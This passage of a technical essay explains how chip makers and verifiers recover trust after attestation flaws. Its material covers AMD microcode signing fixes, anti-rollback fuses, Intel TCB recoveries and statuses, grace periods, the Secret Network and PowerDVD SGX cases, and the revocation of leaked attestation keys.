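The faulty routine is in the processor's ROM, so AMD could not remove it, but AMD's new firmware overrides it. The AMD Secure Processor starts before the main cores, so the firmware can make it install a corrected routine, with a secure hash function, before those cores can try to load a patch.

Customers who use SEV-SNP can check for the repair remotely. AMD says the attestation report should show an SNP firmware version of at least 24 on Milan, the Zen 3 server line, and at least 23 on Genoa, the Zen 4 line. This firmware runs on the Secure Processor, so microcode forged for the main cores should not be able to raise its version number. Naples and Rome, the two older server lines, do not support SEV-SNP, and AMD gives no attested number for them. On Milan, a machine's owner who has extracted the root secret, as Shen and Qin did, can forge a report showing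 version 24 without installing the update.

Software on the machine has a weaker check. Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, compares the processor's microcode revision with the first revision that contains the fix. Cooper (2025), in *x86/ucode*, calls this test "best-effort only", because malicious microcode loaded before Xen starts can make an unrepaired machine look repaired. On machines that look unrepaired, Xen loads only patches whose hashes appear on a list of known AMD patches. Linux added a similar list in version 6.14.

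### Machines that stopped getting patches

The corrected routine requires a new signature format that unrepaired processors cannot verify, so a machine with old firmware cannot load AMD's newest microcode. According to Ubuntu, if an old version of Linux tries to load it, the machine may end up with the microcode in its outdated firmware, which is worse than what it had before.

In October 2025 AMD included a second patch that brings Zen 3 and Zen 4 machines in this position to the highest version that still uses the old format. AMD wrote that it did so to "not fully abandon" them. Ubuntu describes the release of 27 October 2025 as the final one for unrepaired machines. De Moraes Holschuh (2025), who packages the microcode for the Linux distribution Debian, warns that these machines remain vulnerable to EntrySign and to every flaw that AMD later fixes in microcode.

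Cooper notes that Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors can still take patches from the operating system once they have the new firmware, which implies that Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors lose this ability. The transition also delayed patches for everyone else. Ubuntu decided to ship newer microcode only with versions of Linux that can choose the right patch, and in April 2026 only its latest release had both the newer microcode and a suitable version of Linux.

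Many owners who don't update their firmware mean no harm. In *Xen Security Notice 2 (CVE-2024-35347) AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Chapman (2025), who administers a good number of Zen machines, complains that almost no motherboard maker offers a reliable way to save firmware settings and restore them after an update, so someone has to reconfigure each machine by hand. Some boards may never get an update. Solar Designer replied with AMD's note and said it meant no future updates for such machines.

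In Divested's *Resigning ucode to mitigate security issues* (2025), a software project used the flaw to get around this, offering newer AMD fixes that it had re-signed in the old format. Unrepaired processors accept these fixes for the same reason they accept an attacker's patches. Users also have to turn off the Linux list of known patches, which was there to protect them. Chapman admits that this is ugly, but argues that the risk of running old microcode keeps growing and may eventually be greater. That is a reasonable argument for an honest owner, but the workaround doesn't help a verifier, because the machine still has no working signature check.

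### Old versions with valid signatures

When the EntrySign patch leaked in January 2025, someone on the mailing list asked whether an attacker could defeat it by downgrading, and Ormandy was not yet sure. Every signed update raises this question, because the maker's signature on the old version stays valid after the fix. Reinstalling the old version to bring the flaw back is called rollback.

One defence is a counter in the chip's fuses. Each release carries a security version number, and the chip rejects any release whose number is lower than the counter. Once a fixed release is running, it burns more fuses to raise the counter. In a simple design, the counter's value is the number of burned fuses, so every increase uses up at least one. An ordinary binary number would not work, because going from 3 (binary 011) to 4 (binary 100) would mean resetting two bits, and a burned fuse cannot be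 reset. With 32 fuses, the maker can raise the minimum up to 32 times. After that it can still publish fixes, but it can no longer block the versions that came before them, so makers have good reason to raise the number only for security fixes. Milan chips have no such barrier against old boot loaders, which is why Shen and Qin could begin their attack with one.

A maker can also enforce a minimum version without using fuses. Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2023) describes a design for future processors in which each microcode patch has its own security version number. Once the processor has loaded a patch, it refuses any with a lower number. Intel intends this to stop an attacker who has taken over the operating system from bringing back a flaw on a running machine. The owner is harder to stop, because a reset generally clears the microcode, and someone who controls the firmware may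 then be able to start the machine with an older patch. In that case, the verifier has to notice the lower version in the attestation.

The least selective method is to retire the key that signed the old versions, an option AMD had for Naples. The chip then rejects every release signed with that key, including those without the flaw, so the maker must first sign the current firmware with a new key. The number of keys is also limited. Caliptra, for example, has four, which allows three replacements.

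### What the barriers cost

If a security patch makes a data centre's servers crash, the operator would normally go back to the previous version, but an anti-rollback barrier may prevent this. Intel's 2023 design therefore lets the operator try a patch before committing to its version number.

In one of Intel's examples, a processor at version 3 loads a patch with version number 7 and a stated minimum of 5. The processor raises its floor to 5 immediately and holds 7 as pending. Until the operator commits, it behaves as follows:

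| Version of the next patch | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Refused, because it is below the floor |
| 5 or 6 | Accepted, so the operator can still step back |
| 7 | Accepted |
| 8 | Refused until the operator commits to 7 |

After the operator commits, the processor accepts nothing below version 7. Even before that, the operator cannot return to version 3, the one known to work on these servers. Intel set this earlier minimum to keep very old flaws from coming back, but it means that a machine that has missed several updates loses its fallback immediately. Intel does not force operators to commit. If they never do, the older versions remain available to attackers too, and the processor will reject newer patches with a higher number.

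A barrier in fuses carries a greater risk because nobody can undo it. Many computers keep a backup copy of their firmware. If the fuses block the backup's version and the main copy is later damaged, the chip rejects the only intact firmware and the machine will not start. A careful operator updates both copies before burning the fuses, though this means losing the old version altogether.

Microsoft's handling of old Windows boot loaders shows how such worries can delay enforcement for years. In January 2022 the company fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass Secure Boot, but it did not add the vulnerable boot loaders to the list of revoked programs in PC firmware, so PCs continued to accept them. BlackLotus, malware that researchers identified in early 2023, used one of them to bypass Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines.

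Microsoft released a further fix and revocations in May 2023, but administrators had to enable the protection themselves. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* urges them to test thoroughly before applying any revocation. Microsoft also warns that even reformatting the disk will not remove one. A PC that blocks an old boot loader also will not start from installation disks or recovery drives that contain it, so an administrator may discover the problem only when trying to recover a broken machine.

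By May 2026, more than four years after the first fix, Microsoft had yet to take the broadest step, which was to revoke a 2011 certificate behind many Windows boot loaders. In a Microsoft Tech Community discussion that month, an administrator was alarmed to learn that Microsoft intended to do so later that year. Certificates from 2011 also began to expire in June. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, PCs without the 2023 replacements still start normally but can no longer receive new revocation lists. The least well-maintained PCs therefore keep trusting any old boot loaders that their last list did not revoke.

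### When the owner refuses

An anti-rollback counter rises only when someone installs the release that raises it. An owner who wants to keep a flaw can decline the update, and the chip then keeps its old signature check and its fuses stay unburned. Researchers who study AMD's microcode do this openly. Kollenda's conference talk *The Angry Path to Zen* presents tools for writing custom microcode on Zen processors and notes that unpatched machines remain available for this. Forged microcode disappears when the power goes off, but an owner can load it again at the next start.

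An AMD machine whose owner refuses the repair also misses every later microcode fix. That matters to a company worried about intruders, but much less to an owner who is the attacker and may keep the machine off other people's networks. The maker cannot force a patch onto such a machine. A verifier can reject its attestations and withhold data, network access or paid work, but an owner who needs none of these can keep running anything on the processor.

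## Trusted computing base recovery in practice

A verifier needs information about which versions count as unpatched before it can refuse an unpatched machine. Intel supplies this information for SGX and TDX through TCB recoveries, which it numbers in sequence, and the February 2026 recovery was number 21.

### One recovery from start to finish

Recovery 21 repaired the TDX module, Intel-signed software that manages protected virtual machines and prevents the cloud provider from accessing them. Over five months in 2025, Google's cloud security team reviewed the module with Intel's researchers, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. They examined how the module moves a running protected virtual machine to another server and how it runs further virtual machines inside a protected one. Google's engineers found five vulnerabilities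 and 35 lesser weaknesses or possible improvements.

Intel generally keeps a flaw secret until it has a fix. On 10 February 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory on flaws in the TDX module, which it rated high in severity. One was a race condition, an error in the timing of operations, that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. The same day, Intel began offering verifiers new signed reference data, which lists the versions of components such as the microcode and the TDX module and indicates which versions Intel still considers secure.

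The server operator then has to install the fix. For fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, Intel specifies version 1.5.24 of the module. The operator can sometimes install it without a restart, as with some microcode patches. After a recovery that changes the processor's own version numbers, the operator also has to fetch a new certificate for each processor. Scott_R_Intel told operators that they had to do this even when Intel corrected its mistaken reference data for recovery 19, and that they also had to refresh any stored copies of the data.

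An attestation signed before the update still shows the old module, so the customer requests a new attestation. The verifier checks its signatures up to Intel's root certificate, compares the versions with the reference data and obtains a status. The customer then has to decide whether that status is good enough. In its review of TDX, Google notes that customers can use a service run by Intel or Google for the checking but must "ultimately own that decision".

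### What the statuses mean

Six statuses are possible, as Intel explains in the guide to Trust Authority, its verification service.

| Status | State of the machine | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Has the latest updates, and no known advisory applies | Nothing |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Has the latest updates, but a flaw remains that only the protected program can work around | A change to that program |
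| ConfigurationNeeded | Has the latest updates, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | A change of setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems | Both changes |
| OutOfDate | Lacks an update from the latest recovery | The update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Lacks an update and has an unsafe setting | The update and a change of setting |

A machine with every update installed can still fall short of UpToDate, the top status. A common reason is hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once, because several SGX flaws leak data from one stream to the other. For ÆPIC Leak, a 2022 flaw that exposed the contents of SGX enclaves, Intel lists no way to reach UpToDate. A patched machine gets SWHardeningNeeded, or ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded if hyper-threading is on, so a verifier that accepts only UpToDate rejects every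 affected processor. UpToDate also covers only flaws that Intel has committed to fix, which excludes the physical attack by Chuang and colleagues.

The verifier's own software may need a repair too. Starting with recovery 18 in late 2024, Intel's verification library sometimes left advisories about the TDX module out of the list it returned with the status. The status was correct, but a verifier that accepted out-of-date machines and rejected only those with certain flaws needed the list. The problem continued in recovery 20, and Intel released a corrected library in late 2025. Intel (2026) published an advisory in August 2026 about missing security information in versions 1.14 to 1.23 of the library, which version 1.24 fixes.

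### Early and standard reference data

The same machine can be up to date for one verifier and out of date for another. Intel publishes new reference data when it discloses flaws, but a verifier gets the data then only if it requests the "early" version or specifies the recovery by number. A verifier that requests "standard" data, or doesn't specify a version, gets it 12 months later.

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
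|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

If the operator of a fourth-generation Xeon server with TDX had installed everything required by recovery 18, in November 2024, and nothing since, the server would have lacked the fixes from recoveries 20 and 21 on 1 March 2026. A verifier using early data would have rated it OutOfDate, but one using the default data, which was still that of recovery 18, could have rated it UpToDate.

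A new recovery often begins before the previous one has become standard. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* therefore announced that verifiers could also request the data for a recovery between the standard one and the newest. As of December 2026, the default data is for recovery 20.

On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX that could leak data, and wrote that another TCB recovery "is planned", without giving its number or date. In a separate advisory that day, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in TDX module versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, including the version that had fixed the flaws addressed in recovery 21.

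Flashbots, which runs blockchain software under TDX, responded to other advisories from that day. Its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) says Flashbots had mitigated the relevant flaws in all affected systems before Intel disclosed them, and would soon patch some other hosts it considered at little risk. The update lists Flashbots' module version as 1.5.25, which is in the range affected by the three module flaws if Flashbots uses those Xeons. Until Intel publishes new reference data, a verifier that relies on Intel's status cannot reject a machine for running that version.

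### When a processor leaves support

Intel eventually stops maintaining each processor, and verifiers that use current reference data then stop accepting it. Support ends in two stages. After the end of servicing updates, Intel no longer provides fixes to the general market but may sell extended support. After the end of servicing lifetime, it provides no fixes and no longer assesses the processor for flaws. According to Intel, a machine with such a processor cannot get any positive result, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in it. This rule is sensible because a lack of advisories means little once Intel has stopped assessing the processor.

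However, the change takes effect late. Intel says the reference data reflects each date only starting with the next recovery, and at first only for verifiers that request the early or newest data. If the next recovery comes six months after a processor's lifetime ends, a verifier using the default may keep accepting that processor for 18 months after Intel stopped checking it.

### How long the firmware takes

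In sgx.fail, van Schaik and colleagues measured how long machines waited for a fix. They downloaded every firmware update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a particular product. The flaws became public between 2018 and 2020, and each required a TCB recovery.

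HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days from disclosure to updated firmware, and Lenovo the slowest, with 125. The median across manufacturers was 52 days. These figures understate the delays, because the researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had received one by the end of the survey. The figures also exclude the time owners took to install the updates. The researchers could not measure installation remotely, but they suspect that many machines stay unpatched, since owners usually have to install firmware by hand and a failed update can damage the motherboard.

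Microsoft also distributed fixes for the six flaws through Windows, three within a week of disclosure and the others after 50 to 83 days. But at the time, attestation did not reflect fixes loaded this way, so verifiers that required proof of a fix had to wait for the firmware updates, which took longer to arrive.

### Secret Network

Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $150 million in October 2022, lost its guarantee of privacy while waiting for a trusted computing base recovery. It keeps transactions confidential by processing them inside SGX enclaves. Every node's enclave held the same 32-byte master secret, the consensus seed, which had not changed since the network began. Anyone with the seed could derive the keys to every confidential transaction and account balance.

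A new node had to pass attestation before an existing node would send it the encrypted seed. The new node then stored the seed on disk, encrypted with a key protected by its processor, and did not have to attest again after restarts or upgrades. Running such a node required no financial stake.

ÆPIC Leak let the owner of an affected machine read secrets out of its enclaves. sgx.fail gives this timeline:

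| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The flaw's discoverers report it privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The sgx.fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and contact its developers |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops accepting new nodes |
| 2 November 2022 | It reopens to processors without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's recovery begins, allowing patched machines of affected types to rejoin |

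Two months after disclosure, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted, although attack code was public. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023 and brought it forward only after the researchers contacted the company. Popular servers and desktops still did not receive it until January 2023.

Secret Network's users believed that its hardware requirements excluded the affected processors. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with an affected Xeon, registered it as an ordinary node and extracted the seed. They tested the attack only on their own transactions. An attacker with the seed could read confidential balances and transfers but could not, in general, steal funds or issue new tokens, because the network did not rely on SGX to prevent either.

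The freeze came 56 days after the flaw became public. During that time, anyone with an affected machine could have joined and obtained an encrypted copy of the seed without expertise. The extraction required an expert, but an attacker could do it offline months later. Neither the freeze nor Intel's recovery could prevent that, since the attacker already had the copy and could leave the machine unpatched. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The estimate excludes attackers who prepared without leaving a record on the blockchain.

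### New secrets and old ones

Secret Network later moved to a freshly generated seed. Someone with only the old seed can still read transactions made before the move, but not later ones. The blockchain is public, and a patch cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Nobody knows whether anyone other than the researchers extracted the old seed. Van Schaik and colleagues advise users to assume that every transaction made under it is compromised.

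In any application, TCB recovery lets a verifier withhold new secrets from unpatched machines, but it cannot recall secrets the verifier has already sent. How much an attacker gains from a stolen secret depends largely on the application's design. If Secret Network had replaced its seed every month and its nodes had reliably erased the old one, someone who stole the seed in September 2022 could have read about a month of transactions and the current balances, instead of the network's entire history.

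sgx.fail recommends using several keys instead of one master key, and admitting new machines by invitation while a known flaw remains unpatched. It also suggests that Secret Network could stop registration automatically as soon as someone discloses a new SGX flaw. That would have shut out anyone who tried to join after reading about ÆPIC Leak, but not an attacker who had found the flaw independently and joined before August.

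### PowerDVD

PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner, who might otherwise copy the films. Intel's attestation service correctly identified unpatched machines, but PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, accepted them anyway.

Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched PC using Foreshadow, a flaw that had been public since August 2018. With the key, they made CyberLink's code appear to be running in a genuine enclave when it was running outside SGX. CyberLink's server then sent them the disc keys, even though the PC's status was GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, the older attestation service's term for a machine that needs a recovery. The researchers used these keys to play an unmodified disc in a free video player on a computer without SGX.

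CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept unpatched PCs. Many of its customers would struggle to update firmware, and Intel had dropped SGX from newer PC processors, leaving the company with a shrinking set of old machines. Refusing the unpatched ones would have turned away paying customers, and film studios would presumably bear most of the losses from copying.

The researchers suggest that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups, each with different disc keys. If a pirated film appeared, the company could trace it to a group and revoke that group's keys for future discs. The revoked keys would still open discs already on sale.

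### Grace periods

A grace period is the time during which a verifier still accepts machines without the latest fix. CyberLink in effect gave its customers an unlimited one. Intel allows shorter ones because operators cannot update every machine at once. A cloud provider may have thousands of servers to restart, and a PC owner may have to wait for the manufacturer. Intel warns that a verifier could cut off a large share of its users if it immediately refused all unpatched machines.

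In the older system, Intel's service checked every attestation and applied one grace period to everyone. According to Intel, some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none. In the newer system, verifiers obtain the reference data and can set their own policies. A company that runs its own servers can delay loading new data until the old data expires, usually after 30 days. A verifier that wants more control can write a rule for each application.

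Intel's Trust Authority guide includes a sample rule that accepts an outdated machine until seven months after the date of its version level. A TDX server at a level dated 12 August 2025 would become OutOfDate on 10 February 2026, but a verifier using this rule would accept it until 12 March. Another sample rule rejects machines affected by particular advisories. By combining such rules, a verifier could give operators time to apply most fixes while rejecting machines that lack an urgent one.

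In *Act now*, Beekman (2025) argues that Intel's default had become far too lenient. Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells products for this kind of protected computing and so has a commercial interest. Several sets of reference data are valid at once, all signed under the same Intel root certificate. Until April 2025, a verifier that relied on that root alone could not distinguish an older set from the newest. A cloud provider that had skipped an update could therefore get its machines through verification by presenting the older data, a rollback of the reference data rather than the firmware.

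At first the valid sets were at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. Intel responded by publishing a signed list of current data numbers, which lets a verifier recognise old data, but only if its software checks the list.

During a grace period, the people whose secrets are on the machines bear the risk, including cloud customers, Secret Network's users and the film studios. They may not have chosen the period or even know about it. Under immediate refusal, the operators and users of unpatched machines lose service, sometimes before the manufacturer has released a fix.

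A verifier can reduce this conflict by treating new machines more strictly than existing ones. Secret Network's freeze, for example, denied the seed to new nodes while existing nodes kept running. But existing nodes may also be vulnerable, and they continue to receive new data, so a freeze is only a temporary measure.

Grace periods are hardest to justify when the machine's owner may be the attacker. A hostile owner can use the time meant for installing the update to extract secrets with a published attack while the machine still passes attestation. In these cases, refusing unpatched machines immediately is the better default, even though it also hurts honest owners who are waiting for firmware.

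### Downfall and after

Intel handled the next major flaw, Downfall, better. It became public on 8 August 2023, almost exactly a year after ÆPIC Leak. It leaked data from processor registers that often hold encryption keys, and it affected a much wider range of processors, including many Xeons in cloud servers. That quarter, Intel released microcode for every affected processor family that van Schaik and colleagues list except Skylake, from 2015, which had reached the end of its support.

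This time Intel offered the new reference data on the day of disclosure to verifiers that asked for it, so applications that checked attestations against this data could refuse unpatched machines immediately. After ÆPIC Leak, applications relying on Intel's older service had to wait 112 days for the recovery to begin, unless they found their own way to exclude affected machines, as Secret Network did.

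By default, verifiers now get new reference data from Intel 12 months after disclosure. Intel's earlier guidance was that they would normally get it after six to eight weeks. Verifiers that follow Intel's announcements and request the data early are better protected than they were in 2022, but those that keep the default may accept machines with publicly known flaws for a year.

Early data also does not shorten the embargo. Intel knew about ÆPIC Leak for eight months before it became public, and about Downfall for nearly a year. Anyone who found either flaw independently during that time could have exploited it on a machine that passed every check.

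## Revoking attestation keys

A TCB recovery shuts out an attacker whose stolen key belongs to an old version. But a key taken from a fully patched machine passes every version check, so the verifier has to refuse the key itself. The maker tells verifiers which keys to refuse, either by publishing a list or by answering queries about particular certificates. The chip can still sign statements after its key is revoked, and a verifier that never checks for revocation will still accept them.

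### From one chip to a whole authority

Intel publishes three revocation lists for SGX: one for the certificates of single-processor machines, one for those of multi-processor machines, and one for the authorities that issue these certificates. A machine's certificate is valid for about 7 years, an authority's for about 15 years, and the root certificate until the end of 2049, so waiting for a stolen key's certificate to expire is not practical.

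A maker or verifier can withdraw trust at four levels:

| What loses trust | What the verifier checks | Honest owners who lose out |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's certificate | Whether its serial number is on the maker's list | None if the owner took the key, one if somebody else did |
| A firmware version | Whether the version is below the required minimum | Everyone who has not updated, until they do |
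| A product line | The model identifier in the certificate, or the key that the line shares | Everyone who owns that product |
| An issuing authority | Whether a certificate further up the chain is on a list | Everyone whose certificate the authority signed, until they get a new one |

Revoking Intel's certificate for one version level leaves the machine's other certificates valid. To revoke a single chip completely, a verifier can block the identifier that all those certificates share.

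Revoking a shared key is much more disruptive, as the maker of the Keystone hardware wallet, a small device that protects the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency, found in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), an attacker broke into the company's website and obtained the key that the wallets use to prove they are genuine. Each device stores this key in memory that can be written only once. Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices, but rejecting the old key outright would make every wallet already sold fail the check.

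Keystone therefore told customers to rely on the delivery date. A wallet that passes the check counts as genuine if it arrived before 20 October, the day Keystone discovered the intrusion. The owner of a wallet that arrived later with the old key has to ask the company. Keystone has not disclosed when the attacker first got in, so the rule could miss counterfeits delivered before 20 October, although the company has reported none.

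An issuing authority's keys can be compromised too. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that this had happened to the private keys behind eight certificates that the company eMudhra used to issue website certificates. Weak random numbers had made the keys insecure, and anyone could forge a certificate for any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google blocked the eight keys in Chrome without users having to update or restart the browser. A legitimate website can get a certificate from another authority fairly easily, but a chip with a factory-installed key often can't. For example, Google introduced a new root certificate for Android attestation in 2026, but *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that older phones with factory keys will keep using the old one. Withdrawing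 the old root would make attestation fail on all of those phones.

A weakness in the cryptography would affect even more machines. In December 2026 Google announced that Chrome will show full-page warnings from March 2027 for websites whose certificates depend on an authority key of the P-256 type. Simons (2026), in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn't playing around with security*, reports that this came shortly after the US government warned of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Intel's 2020 specification uses P-256 for the keys of the root, the authorities and the machines. If an attacker could calculate these private keys from the public ones, they could also forge Intel's revocation lists, so the lists would not help.

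### Revoking a signer nobody can identify

Intel's first attestation scheme for SGX, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), was designed to hide which chip had signed a statement. It used a group signature, in which each chip in a large group has its own private key but a single public key verifies all their signatures. The verifier learns that a genuine member of the group signed, but gets no serial number to look up.

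EPID can still exclude a stolen key. Each chip has a secret number f. With every signature it sends a random value B and

K = B^f

together with a proof that f belongs to a member of the group. The calculation takes place in a mathematical structure where computing K from B and f is easy but nobody knows a practical way to get f back from K.

If the stolen secret becomes public, the issuer adds it to a list of exposed keys. For each listed secret f_1, the verifier computes B^(f_1) and compares the result with K. If they match, the signature was made with that key. Because B changes every time, the verifier can't compute these values in advance, so with 10,000 keys on the list, it may have to do 10,000 calculations for each attestation.

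Often only the thief has the key, and the issuer has only a suspicious signature. The issuer can list the values B_1 and K_1 from that signature. Every chip in the group then has to prove, without revealing its own secret f, that f does not satisfy K_1 = B_1^f. The chip that made the suspect signature cannot do this, so verifiers reject it. This list takes more computation than the first because honest chips also have to produce a proof for each entry, which the verifier has to check. A list of 10,000 suspect signatures adds 10,000 proofs to every attestation. If the suspicion was wrong, an honest chip loses access, and the issuer does not know whose chip it is.

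As a last resort, the issuer can revoke the whole group, which excludes every member until it joins a new one.

Anonymity also makes theft harder to notice. When B is random each time, a verifier can't distinguish a thousand chips that each sign once from one stolen key used a thousand times. In EPID's second mode, a chip always uses the same B for a given verifier and so always produces the same K. The verifier can then count how often each key appears, but it can also link all of a chip's visits. Intel's newer scheme, which uses separate certificates for each machine, gives up this anonymity. In return, a verifier can look up a serial number in a long revocation list almost as quickly as in a short one.

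### Android's leaked keys

On older Android models, many phones share an attestation key so that nobody can use it to track a particular phone. Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* suggests that manufacturers could use a single key for a whole model unless they make at least 100,000 units. If the key leaks from one phone and Google revokes it, every phone with that key fails attestation. Under the suggested rule, that could be close to 100,000 phones, nearly all belonging to people who did nothing wrong.

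Keys leak partly because of how manufacturers installed them. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes keyboxes, files that contain a key and its certificates. Manufacturers are supposed to encrypt each file so that only the intended phone can use it, but some have shipped unencrypted ones, which work on any phone. According to Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026), one manufacturer published a firmware package that contained the keys needed to decrypt a keybox. Attackers can also extract keys through flaws in a phone's TEE. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for mass fraud, and most useful to people who control the device and can manage how they reuse the key, such as owners who have modified their phones and still want apps to accept them.

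Google publishes the revoked keys in a single list that anyone can download. Barnes and Willden (2019) announced it in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* as a replacement for an earlier system that was not flexible enough. Each entry identifies a certificate by its serial number and marks it as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. It can also give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. The format has no field for the date of revocation or the number of phones that share the key, so outsiders can count the entries but cannot tell from the list how many owners are affected or how long Google took to revoke a key.

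Google states that it usually adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It tends to wait longer if it can first securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys traded online commonly last from days to a couple of weeks once they become visible at scale. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that the company sees keyboxes in malicious use an average of two months before they are revoked. Licel sells this information to banks and other firms, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Still, the figures are compatible, because Google counts from when it discovers a leak and Licel from when it first sees misuse.

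Verifiers can add further delay. Chan's change to Android's code, *Store certificate revocation status locally*, lets a phone without an internet connection accept certificates it has checked against the revocation list in the past 30 days. Suppose a thief starts using a key on 1 March and Google revokes it on 1 May. A phone that last checked the key on 30 April could keep accepting it offline until 30 May, three months after the misuse began.

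Google has been replacing the shared factory keys, partly because revoking them was so disruptive. As more services came to depend on attestation, a revocation could seriously affect the phone's owner (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*). Newer phones receive certificates that generally last up to two months. Google can stop issuing these certificates to phones with software it knows to be compromised, and it can revoke a single phone's key.

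### Keys that never reach a list

Google says it commonly learns that an Android key has leaked when its staff notice something odd in attestation data, someone finds the key on a public website, or a researcher reports it. A thief who tells nobody and uses the key sparingly may avoid all three. Revocation lists therefore mostly contain keys that thieves published, sold or overused, or that researchers extracted and reported.

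Some Android developers now hide stolen attestation keys. Guardsquare describes a method in which one phone holds the key and signs attestations for many others over the internet. Customers, rivals and the companies that compile revocation lists never see the key, so they can't leak it. If the key ends up on a revocation list anyway, the operator can switch to another without changing anything on customers' phones.

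A verifier can look for signs of such sharing. Guardsquare suggests checking whether a key issued to one manufacturer appears on another manufacturer's phones, or whether a key that belongs to one phone appears on several. A sudden increase in a key's use is another sign. These checks work much better with individual keys than with shared ones, because if 100,000 phones legitimately use the same key, a few dozen more of the same model are hard to notice.

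Even these checks fail against an owner who extracts the key from their own chip and uses it only to lie about that chip, because the verifier sees one key used in one place at the expected rate. An owner might do this to defeat an on-chip control, for instance by reporting that an AI chip is running approved software when it is not. To detect this, a verifier would need evidence from outside the attestation system, such as a physical inspection, a whistleblower's account or power records that do not match the reports.

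When a theft is detected late, the verifier also has to decide what to do with statements it has already accepted. *Aegon* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents on Android phones send signed receipts for the web content they use. Revoking a phone's key causes its new receipts to fail, but receipts that a verifier has already checked stay valid. This lets honest users keep their history, but it also means that a thief's receipts still count if they were checked before the revocation. The verifier could instead reject everything signed since the theft, but the time of the theft is often unknown.

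### Recovery after TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues took valid keys from fully patched Intel servers. Intel noted in its response that they had extended earlier attacks on third-generation Xeons to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Neither company's notice mentions revoking keys.

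Intel could still add a key stolen this way to its revocation lists once it knew about the theft. But the owner could use the same equipment to extract a key from another processor. Each revocation would leave the owner with one fewer processor able to attest, which may be expensive for someone who needs many keys but not for someone who needs only one.

Customers also have to worry about keys stolen before they bought the machine. Elod, who was evaluating TDX, asked on Intel's forum how to recover from such a theft, how long recovery takes and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Elod pointed out that an attacker could take the key from a processor months before it was installed, for example if the processor was later sold second-hand. Elod also asked whether it would help to physically audit the machine,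 then lock and seal it. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

Intel's version-dependent keys could partly solve this problem if the previous owner has only the certification key and no longer has the processor. A recovery that raises the processor's version number should give the processor a new key that the previous owner cannot compute. A lock and seal could then prevent anyone from stealing the new key. The previous owner could still use the old key until verifiers refused the old version. A recovery that changes only other software, such as the TDX module, would not replace the certification key. These measures do not help a verifier if the current owner is the attacker.

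The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation with a genuine statement from a GPU in another computer, so Nvidia had no stolen key of its own to revoke. It could revoke that GPU's certificate, but the attackers could then use a statement from another GPU. Stopping the attack would require revoking the Intel key or tying the GPU's statement more firmly to the server it is in.

### The Gemini Lake key

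In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two root keys for SGX from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel PC processors. Intel (2024) replied that the key was encrypted and that breaking the encryption would affect only the machine the key came from. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* explains that both root keys were encrypted with the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key built into the processor's circuits. Ermolov agreed that the root keys were encrypted, and he could not use them without the Global Wrapping Key, which he did not have.

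On 31 March 2026 he posted that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. The key protects the device-specific secrets of every chip in the line, so its disclosure removes a layer of protection from all of them. An attacker still has to read the encrypted values from each chip to get that chip's secrets.

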